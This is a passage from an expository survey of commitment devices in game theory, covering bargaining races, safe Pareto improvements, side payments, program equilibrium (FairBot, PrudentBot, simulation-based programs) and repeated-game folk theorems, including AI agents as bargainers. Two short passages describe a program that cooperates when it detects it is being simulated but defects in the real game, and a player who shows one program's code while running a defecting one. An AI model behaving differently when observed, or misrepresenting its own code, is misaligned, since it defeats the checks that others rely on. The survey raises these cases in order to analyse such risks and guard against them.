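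People seem to use the power to commit with some restraint. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. They let the second player commit in advance to rejecting low offers, which gives that player the same incentives as someone who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The second players took advantage of this, but less than the theory predicts, and they demanded less than ordinary proposers.

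### Races to commit

If both sides try to commit first, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose two people have to divide 10 units and would split them evenly in an ordinary negotiation. Beforehand, each can try to commit to accepting no less than 9. If only one succeeds, the other accepts the remaining 1 because it is better than nothing. If both succeed, no division satisfies both and each gets 0.

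When attempts to commit always succeed, this is a version of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each player commits with probability 4/5, so they deadlock 64% of the time and each expects only 1.8 units.

Now suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the other. The expected payoffs are:

| | Attempt | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 3.75, 3.75 | 7, 3 |
| Wait | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

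In this prisoner's dilemma, both people try to commit, and they reach deadlock one time in four even though neither has private information. A milder demand would not help much, since a commitment to 6 still conflicts with a commitment to 9. Two commitments to 5 would be compatible, but if committing reduces a person's payoff even slightly, neither has a reason to commit to a share that ordinary negotiation would provide anyway.

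Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed this kind of race in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* reports their finding that conflicting commitments may be unavoidable when the parties can try to commit only before negotiating and cannot be sure of succeeding. In 1982, Vincent Crawford studied a related model in which each side's cost of backing down is known only to that side. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when the cost of backing down is unlikely to be high.

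Conflict is harder to rule out when attempts to commit often fail. In the example, a side that expects the other to attempt a commitment does better by waiting only if attempts succeed more than 80% of the time. Below that, the other side's attempt is likely enough to fail that the first side's own attempt is worth the risk. Neither side then gives way in advance, so deadlock remains possible, though it is less frequent when attempts often fail.

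Commitment causes less conflict in other models. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* derives the power to commit from the cost of conceding, which depends on the players' demands, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. For larger groups, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists when everyone must agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. Committing to an excessive demand is less useful under majority rule because the majority can go ahead without whoever made it.

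AI systems could also end up in such a race. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if their demands clash, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

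### Making conflict cheaper without changing the bargaining

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed a way to reduce the damage from clashing demands without first settling who should give way. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who sends an army and either demands the desert or refrains.

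| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they go to war. A representative could also send no army, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while its victim loses 5. Sending an army is therefore better whatever the other country does. The two governments can improve on this by giving their representatives binding instructions:

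1. Neither representative may send an army. Each may still demand the desert or refrain.
2. Each must treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, perhaps because the representative's pay depends on it.
3. The instructions apply only if both governments give them.

The representatives now face the same table as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, which is harmless and gives each country a payoff of 1. In every other case, both countries get what they would have got before. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off however the original game would have turned out.

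Tossing a coin for the desert would not be safe in this sense. It gives each country 1 on average, but a country that is sure the other will back down expects 2 without the toss, so it will refuse. Both countries may feel sure of this at once. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in the game of chicken, where players may also exaggerate their confidence to get a better deal.

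The second instruction is essential. If the representatives cared about the real payoffs, each would always demand the desert, and a country that would have won it outright would get 1 instead of 2. DiGiovanni identifies a broader form of this problem. A party that expects to lose little from conflict may raise its demands, so others will want assurance that joining the scheme won't make it bargain harder. A party that has already made a crude unconditional commitment may be unable to join.

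The countries may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Suppose a different scheme gave Aliceland the desert whenever their unarmed demands clashed. Both would still prefer this to war, but Bobbesia would rather keep the original scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever scheme the other proposes and still gain. But if both insist on their favourite, they face a bargaining problem again.

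Safe improvements cannot achieve every possible gain. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives might be equally likely to reach an outcome worth 4 to one side and 0 to the other, or the reverse. Each side's expected payoff is then 2. A third outcome would give both sides 3, but always choosing it would not be safe, because the side that would have received 4 would get only 3.

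Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can make safe improvements possible in more games. One of their schemes works as follows in the version of chicken used earlier:

1. The drivers write "swerve" or "straight" on slips of paper and reveal them together. Whatever they have written, both then swerve on the road, which is worth 12 in total.
2. They have bound themselves to payments that leave each with exactly what the written choices would have earned. An outsider receives the rest, which is 0 if both wrote "swerve", 3 if only one did and 12 if neither did.
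3. Before they write anything, the drivers sell the outsider the right to these payments and share the price equally.

The incentives are the same as in the original game, so the drivers should choose as they would have on the road. If the outsider expects the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 4/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 12 = 8/3. At that price, each driver's expected payoff rises from 14/3 to 6. Any positive price leaves both better off whatever they write. But the outsider profits when the drivers clash, so the scheme works only if the outsider cannot influence them.

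Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 to see how often safe improvements exist. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Payments for cooperating

Payments can also change the incentives in the original game. The earlier penalty contract did this in the prisoner's dilemma by making a lone defector pay the cooperator. With a payment of 1.5, cooperating is again dominant:

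| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, no one pays anything.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000) showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that binding offers of payment, made by each player separately, can fail to replace a joint contract even when everyone knows all the payoffs and a court enforces every promise. In their example, two people decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and a second is worth 3 more to each.

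| | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Withhold | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by withholding when the other contributes, so it looks as if the offers have solved the problem. But the row player can do better by promising to pay the column player 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. If the column player's promise stands, the payoffs become:

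| | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Withhold | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player's new promise cancels more than half of the reward for their own contribution, so the row player now prefers to withhold. The column player expects this and contributes because doing so gains them 0.1. The row player ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. The column player can do the same. Each can secure almost 3 if the other makes no offers, but no outcome gives both that much. Jackson and Wilkie found that every equilibrium of this game is inefficient and that the players randomise over their offers.

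Whether offers fail depends on the exact payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, a player who defects has to pay just over 1 to persuade the other to cooperate, which leaves the defector with slightly less than 2. Each player already gets 2 from mutual cooperation, so neither gains by defecting and paying the other to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if each player promises to pay 1 if they defect while the other cooperates.

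Offers of payment can also do harm in games that already have an efficient equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which such an equilibrium pays each player 2. Each player could use a small payment to steer play to another outcome worth nearly 3 to themselves and almost nothing to the other player, so the efficient equilibrium does not survive. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in a certain sense, efficient equilibria survive more often when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

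### More players and more signatures

Unilateral promises work better with three or more players than with two. Jackson and Wilkie proved that, with at least three players, such promises can support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit to avoiding an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if he or she takes it. With two players, the recipient can cancel this commitment by promising to return the money, but with three, a recipient who receives $100 would have to pay back $200 to cancel both promises. Two players can get the same benefit by having a third party with no stake in the game hold deposits. The result assumes that players act alone, since a group of recipients could jointly return the money.

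Requiring both players to sign prevents the trick in the shared project. The row player can propose terms that favor themselves, but the column player can refuse, and neither can add a side promise that undoes the signed contract. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that such contracts, which rule out further unilateral promises, may be necessary when simple offers fail.

Xiong turned the idea into a general procedure. In each round, the players take turns proposing commitments for themselves and then vote on the whole package, which becomes binding only if everyone accepts it. Otherwise they move to the next round or, after the last round, play the game without commitments. Xiong proved that enough rounds lead to an efficient outcome in any finite game where, if one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so are all the others. A player can always reject the first package and get whatever the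 remaining rounds would bring, so adding a round never lowers anyone's payoff. An extra round raises payoffs whenever a Pareto improvement remains available, and since payoffs can't rise forever, enough rounds exhaust these improvements.

This procedure includes every player in the negotiation, but with more than two players, someone may prefer to stay out. Suppose three towns can each pay 5 for a flood barrier that is worth 3 to every town. If all three build, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. If one town refuses to negotiate, the other two still gain by signing a contract to build, which gives each of them 6 − 5 = 1. The town that stayed out gets 6 without paying. A rule that voids the contract unless all three sign would remove the temptation to stay out, but only if the other two would really give up their gain of 1.

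### Coase's argument

These results build on an argument that Ronald Coase made in 1960. Suppose a steel mill's smoke dirties a laundry's washing, and a filter would cost the mill 3 and save the laundry 5. If the mill has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it 4 to install the filter. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the mill installs the filter at its own expense. The filter is installed in both cases, and the legal right determines who pays for it.

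Medema (2020) notes that economists have no agreed statement of the "Coase theorem" and disagree about how relevant it is to real problems. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for it: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. Their experiment tested the first and suggested that property rights have only a limited effect on efficiency. Whether everyone knows the parties' preferences matters a great deal in theory, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed. Hovenkamp (2023) explains that Coase himself saw the costs of bargaining as the main obstacle.

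Jackson and Wilkie's two contributors know each other's payoffs, bargain for free and can rely on the court, but they still reach an inefficient outcome. Coase's argument therefore also depends on how the parties make their offers. Unilateral offers do work for the mill and the laundry, where only one business harms the other.

### Investments made before the bargain

Even a signed contract may leave out something important. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on tools that are useful only for making one buyer's part. The part is worth 10 to the buyer and costs nothing more to make, so the investment would create a joint gain of 4. But once the supplier has bought the tools, the 6 is gone whether or not they trade. If they then split the 10 evenly, the supplier gets 5 and loses 1 overall. A supplier who foresees this won't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

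The buyer would gain by committing not to bargain later. A contract fixing the price at 8 in advance would give the supplier a profit of 2 and the buyer a gain of 2. Timing matters because, as Hovenkamp observes of a prospective farmer, reversing a decision costs more the later it is done. Fearon's rising state has a similar problem because it cannot commit to being moderate once it is strong.

A fixed price works only if the contract describes the part well enough for a court to recognise it. If the parties cannot foresee what design they will need, or cannot prove to a court that a part is defective, the contract is incomplete and they will have to bargain again after the supplier has invested. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership then matters, because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. If the supplier owned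 the buyer's factory, the buyer could no longer threaten to withhold it, but would also have less reason to invest.

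## What can parties achieve if their commitments depend on each other's?

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can gain from a binding promise to cooperate if the other player does and defect otherwise. But if both players make this promise, their promises don't settle what they will do, since both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with them. If one player promises to do the same as the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises.

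Commitments that depend on each other can be impossible to keep together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible.

### Responding to the promise instead of the action

Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by changing what a commitment may depend on. Each player chooses a device, such as an advertisement, a contract or an agent with fixed instructions. A device may respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device produces. An advertisement must therefore determine one selling price for each advertisement the competitor could place. A promise to undercut the competitor's *posted* price by $50 meets this condition. If both shops post $500 and add this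 promise, both sell at $450.

The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two divorcing spouses can each hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's reputations. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse also has a flexible lawyer, and is otherwise aggressive. With the payoffs used earlier, each spouse gets 2 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or has no lawyer, gets at most 1, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers. Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator produced the same payoffs, but it acted for both players, while here each spouse has a separate lawyer.

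Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let promises depend on actions and deal with the circularity afterwards. The players have an agreement if some combination of actions fits all their promises and everyone likes it at least as much as any other combination that fits. Otherwise everyone gets zero. Two promises of "I will if you will" then lead to cooperation, while the two retailers get nothing. The model's results depend heavily on this penalty. With four or more players, promises can sustain any outcome, because no single player can create a new agreement by changing its own promise.

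### The commitment folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues proved one for conditional commitments. They showed that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of payoffs that is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. Feasible payoffs include averages that the players can reach by drawing lots between outcomes.

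Their example of a game in which two players both want the same prize shows how the proof works.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is dominant, so a mediator who only gave advice could not get the players more than 2 each. If they could draw lots for the 10 and stick to the result, each would expect 5. The devices make this possible:

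1. Each player submits a form with three entries: a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the plans match, the players add their numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The plan might award the 10 to the row player if the result is below 0.5 and to the column player otherwise. With 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so the row player fights and the column player relinquishes.
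3. If the plans differ, or if either player leaves the plan blank, both take their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, both players name this plan, pick their numbers at random and write "fight" as the fallback. As in the couple's game of "odd" or "even", neither can influence the draw as long as the other chooses at random. A player who names a different plan gets at most 2. In other games, the fallback is whatever holds the other player to the lowest possible payoff. A player may need to choose it at random so that the other cannot prepare for it.

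Commitment is voluntary in this theorem. A player can leave the plan blank and choose an action as in the original game, and the other player's device cannot detect that choice. No referee chooses the outcome, but something must still make the players carry out what their forms prescribe.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are a natural way to make commitments that depend on each other, because one program can take the text of another as its input. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

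The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, the other gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to papers by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for program games, which covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately. In the game above where players can fight, the highest equal payoff they can reach this way is 3.125 each, instead of 5, when each fights with probability 5/8.

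The exact-copy program is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two programmers had the same idea but used different languages, their programs would also defect against each other. Each programmer could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to know in advance which programs belong on it.

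### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot plays a copy of itself, because each program's choice would be right whether both cooperated or both defected. Neither program seems able to go first. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, can prove about itself. If the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. This is surprising because the quoted sentence looks harmless for any *P*, yet a system can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway.

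The argument for two FairBots, which Vladimir Slepnev found, runs as follows:

1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* has a proof, each program will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both will cooperate. In other words, if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' text and basic logic, so the formal system can prove it too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

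The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can then prove both *L* and that *L* has a proof, so it can prove *P*. Since the system accepts that *P* is true if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. This shows that if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true, which is *L* itself. So *L* has a proof, and *P* follows.

A search through all possible proofs may never end, so no one could run FairBot in this form. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His FairBot checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two copies defect if *k* is too small and cooperate once it is large enough. Critch says he has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. They expected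 both searches to fail, since neither program simply assumes that the other will cooperate. The result also covers programs that differ in their details, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof within its limit. But checking every proof up to a great length would take an enormous amount of computing.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

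### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also run the other program to see what it does, instead of reasoning about it. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and they never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates immediately. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players' programs always cooperate. If *ε* is 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average.

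Suppose one player submits this program and the other submits a program that cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player's expected payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that the player itself cooperates. The second player therefore expects

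1 + 2[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*.

The opponent's expected payoff rises with *p* when *ε* is below 1/2, so its best reply is always to cooperate. With *ε* = 0.1, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.2. If *ε* were above 1/2, the program would cooperate so often regardless of what its opponent does that defecting would yield more.

The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell which one it was in would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) guard against this by not letting each program know how deep in the chain of simulations it is running.

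The table gives each program's expected payoff against four opponents, with *ε* = 0.1.

| | An exact copy | The same program, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Two players may also choose programs that work on different principles. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot cooperates with both after a small change, which is to require only that the other program be likely to defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates with such a program one time in ten, so it would pass if PrudentBot required at least an 80%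 chance of defection but fail if it required 95%. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because a large neural network is easy to run even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its behaviour. However, Oesterheld's program does not extend directly to larger groups. With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, and each of those simulations can start two more. At *ε* = 0.1, the process would end only one time in nine.

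Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Each program uses a list of random numbers to decide how many levels of simulation to run. It gives the programs it simulates a shortened list, which leaves them fewer levels, until the programs at the bottom act without simulating anyone. The levels resemble the rounds of a repeated game because each program can respond to what the others did at earlier levels. If all the programs see the same random numbers, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than its individually rational payoff.

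Simulation achieves less if each program has only its own random numbers. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they share them honestly. A pirate who runs off with the loot gets 14. Two pirates can stop this by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer alone achieves nothing. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off three times in four. The other two programs simulate it independently, and it runs off in each simulation three times in four, so both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. The first pirate then gets 10.75 on average, more than from sharing honestly. The other two could run off as well, but the first pirate would still average more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation alone can't sustain honest sharing in this game. Programs don't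 need shared random numbers in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's action changes each payoff by a fixed amount whatever the others do.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Parties can rarely read each other's code in full, but they may know how similar they are, for example because they learn that the same software produced them both. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how much their decision rules differ. Each player sets a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold.

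Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its player's threshold. That number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more, the gap becomes 0.1. Its agent then cooperates 80% of the time, but the other agent cooperates only 90% of the time, and the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. In the prisoner's dilemma used elsewhere, where the gains from cooperation are smaller, the player would break even at 2.

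Agents that condition their actions on a suitable measure of how much they differ can sustain any individually rational outcome, just as they could by reading each other's code. In symmetric games where the players' actions have separate effects on payoffs, a few natural conditions on the measure ensure that an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium.

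The same paper tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating was a complicated task. The researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. They then trained two networks against each other, and 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, where full cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. Without the first stage of training, the networks generally ended up defecting. With it, they started out almost fully cooperative but lost part of that cooperation as they adapted to each other.

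### Commitments about private information

Players who share the same goal can use their choice of commitment device to tell each other what they know. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at the first player's home, the second player's home or a third place. It takes both players to dig it up, each knows only whether it is at her own home, and they cannot talk. Without devices, they can find it at most two times in three, but with devices they can find it every time. If the treasure is at a player's home, she commits to staying there. If not, she commits to a flexible rule that sends her to the other player's home if the other has committed to staying, and to the third place if the other is also flexible.

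When interests conflict, private information limits what conditional commitments can achieve. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, considered players who commit after learning their private information. In equilibrium, they can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible, individually rational given what each player knows, and incentive compatible. The last condition means that no player would gain if everyone acted as though that player's private information were different. Commitments of this kind therefore can't achieve the trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be unattainable.

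DiGiovanni and Clifton removed the last condition by letting players prove what they know and make disclosure depend on the others' devices. Each device reveals its player's information and follows the agreed plan if all the other devices match the agreed ones. If one player submits something else, the others share their information among themselves, keep it from that player and punish them. Players who take part cannot lie, and every feasible outcome that is individually rational given what each player knows can arise in equilibrium, including the efficient ones.

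Disclosure sometimes works only if it is conditional. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, two countries dispute a territory, and inspectors who check the second country's strength would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose the territory is worth $100 and war would cost each side $10. The second country is equally likely to be strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. War is therefore worth $50 to the second country if it is strong and $20 if it is weak. The first country does best to offer $20, for an average payoff of $55, even though a strong opponent will refuse and fight.

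A strong country could prove its strength by letting the inspectors in, but it keeps them out because the first country would then offer only $50, which is no better than war, and could also attack the weak point. Now suppose the second country can admit the inspectors on condition that the first has committed not to attack and to offer $55 to a strong country or $25 to a weak one. A weak country can't pass for a strong one because the inspectors would find out. War never happens, the first country's average payoff rises to $60, and the second country gains $5 whether it is strong or weak.

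If the country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to lack this option, because an agent that shares its source code or all the parameters of its neural network may reveal much more than the other side needs to know. They also designed programs, based on Oesterheld's simulating program, that make these conditional disclosures. The programs sometimes cooperate or disclose unconditionally, which leaves them slightly open to exploitation. In 2022 they wrote that such abilities were beyond the systems of the time.

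### Choosing an equilibrium and trusting the code

The folk theorems show which outcomes players can achieve, but not which one they will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defecting is still an equilibrium, and so is a plan that gives one player 2.4 and the other 1.2. Conditional commitments can also leave everyone worse off than having none. In the game of chicken, two drivers could each submit a form with a plan to crash with probability 3/5 and otherwise both swerve. Each expects 2.4, compared with 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium without commitments. If the fallback is to go straight, neither driver gains by abandoning the plan, because a driver who does so gets at most 2.

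Talk can help the players choose an agreement, which a contract then enforces. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of blank contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If they can't speak, they are unlikely to pick the same contract, but a short conversation will probably be enough. If each side prefers a different contract, though, they again face a battle of the sexes.

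Players who commit by submitting programs that can read each other's code can't rely on those programs working well together unless they consult each other first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs that work well together all aim for mutual cooperation, which is the obvious fair outcome. In chicken, there is less reason to expect the programs to be compatible. A program that always goes straight gets its way against one that reads its opponent's code and swerves to avoid a crash, but if both players submit programs that always go straight, they crash. Letting programs read each other's code therefore doesn't end the race to commit if each player must choose a program before knowing what the other has chosen.

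All these devices also require some reliable information about the other side. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about how much a device can achieve if the other player can't observe it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that secret instructions to an agent could not really change the equilibrium, while Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that they could change payoffs a great deal under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

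Reading an opponent's code helps only if that code is what actually runs. A player could show its opponent FairBot and then run a program that always defects, which would score 3 against an honest FairBot that had found its proof. When a company runs an AI agent on its own computers, outsiders may be unable to check for such a switch. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared public ledger, come closer to meeting this requirement because anyone can read the code and no single party controls the computers that run it.

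## How far can repeated dealings replace enforcement?

Parties who can't read each other's code or go to court may still keep an agreement if they expect to deal with each other again, because cheating now could lose them the benefits of cooperation later. This deters a party from cheating only if later dealings are likely enough and it expects the other side to find out and respond.

### Cooperation under the threat of permanent punishment

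Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they play another. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. If both keep cooperating, each expects a total of

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

A player who defects gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

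2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

At *δ* = 1/2 the game lasts only two rounds on average, so the players do not need to expect a long game. The same condition applies to players who are sure of another round but value its payoffs at *δ* times today's. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect from now on does best to defect too.

### The folk theorem

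Grim trigger punishes a defector by returning to an equilibrium of the single game. James Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can use this method to sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to such an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a stronger result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. With two players, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each more than the player could guarantee alone can arise in equilibrium if *δ* is close enough to 1. In their equilibria, the players would want to carry out every punishment if the occasion arose.

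That requirement matters because harsh punishments often hurt the punisher. In the game of chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, but a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 7. The drivers could agree that if either goes straight, both will go straight in the next round and crash, and then return to swerving. If either swerves to avoid the crash, the punishment starts again.

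- In a normal round, going straight gains a driver 1 now and costs 6 in the next round. It does not pay if *δ* is at least 1/6.
- In a punishment round, a driver who swerves gets 2 instead of 0, but waits another round for the payoff of 6. It does not pay if *δ* is at least 1/3.

If *δ* is at least 1/3, both drivers would therefore carry out the crash, so the threat deters cheating and the crash never happens. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players follows this pattern, with a punishment long enough to cancel any gain from cheating.

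With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who punish. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this condition fails. Three players each choose one of two actions, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions from each other, but they also get 0, and any later reward for them would also go to the player they punished. In every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, each player gets at least 1/4 on average, however patient the players are.

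The folk theorem describes possible outcomes, including bad ones. In chicken, patient drivers could be in an equilibrium worth 3 each, less than the 14/3 each would get in the mixed equilibrium of the single game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is an equilibrium at any *δ*.

### A known last round

If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change this, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument depends on the one-round game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, players can play a good one at the end as a reward for earlier cooperation.

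In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. A simple version by Fudenberg and Maskin shows how. Suppose each player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will follow grim trigger regardless of self-interest. Consider an ordinary player with *n* rounds left, when no one has defected yet:

1. Defecting now reveals that the player is ordinary, and both then defect to the end. This yields at most 3 + (*n* − 1) = *n* + 2.
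2. Cooperating until the other defects yields 2*n* against a grim-trigger player. Against an ordinary player, it yields at least *n* − 1, since the worst case is a loss in this round followed by mutual defection.
3. The expected payoff from cooperating is therefore at least 0.1 × 2*n* + 0.9(*n* − 1) = 1.1*n* − 0.9. This is at least *n* + 2 when *n* is 29 or more.

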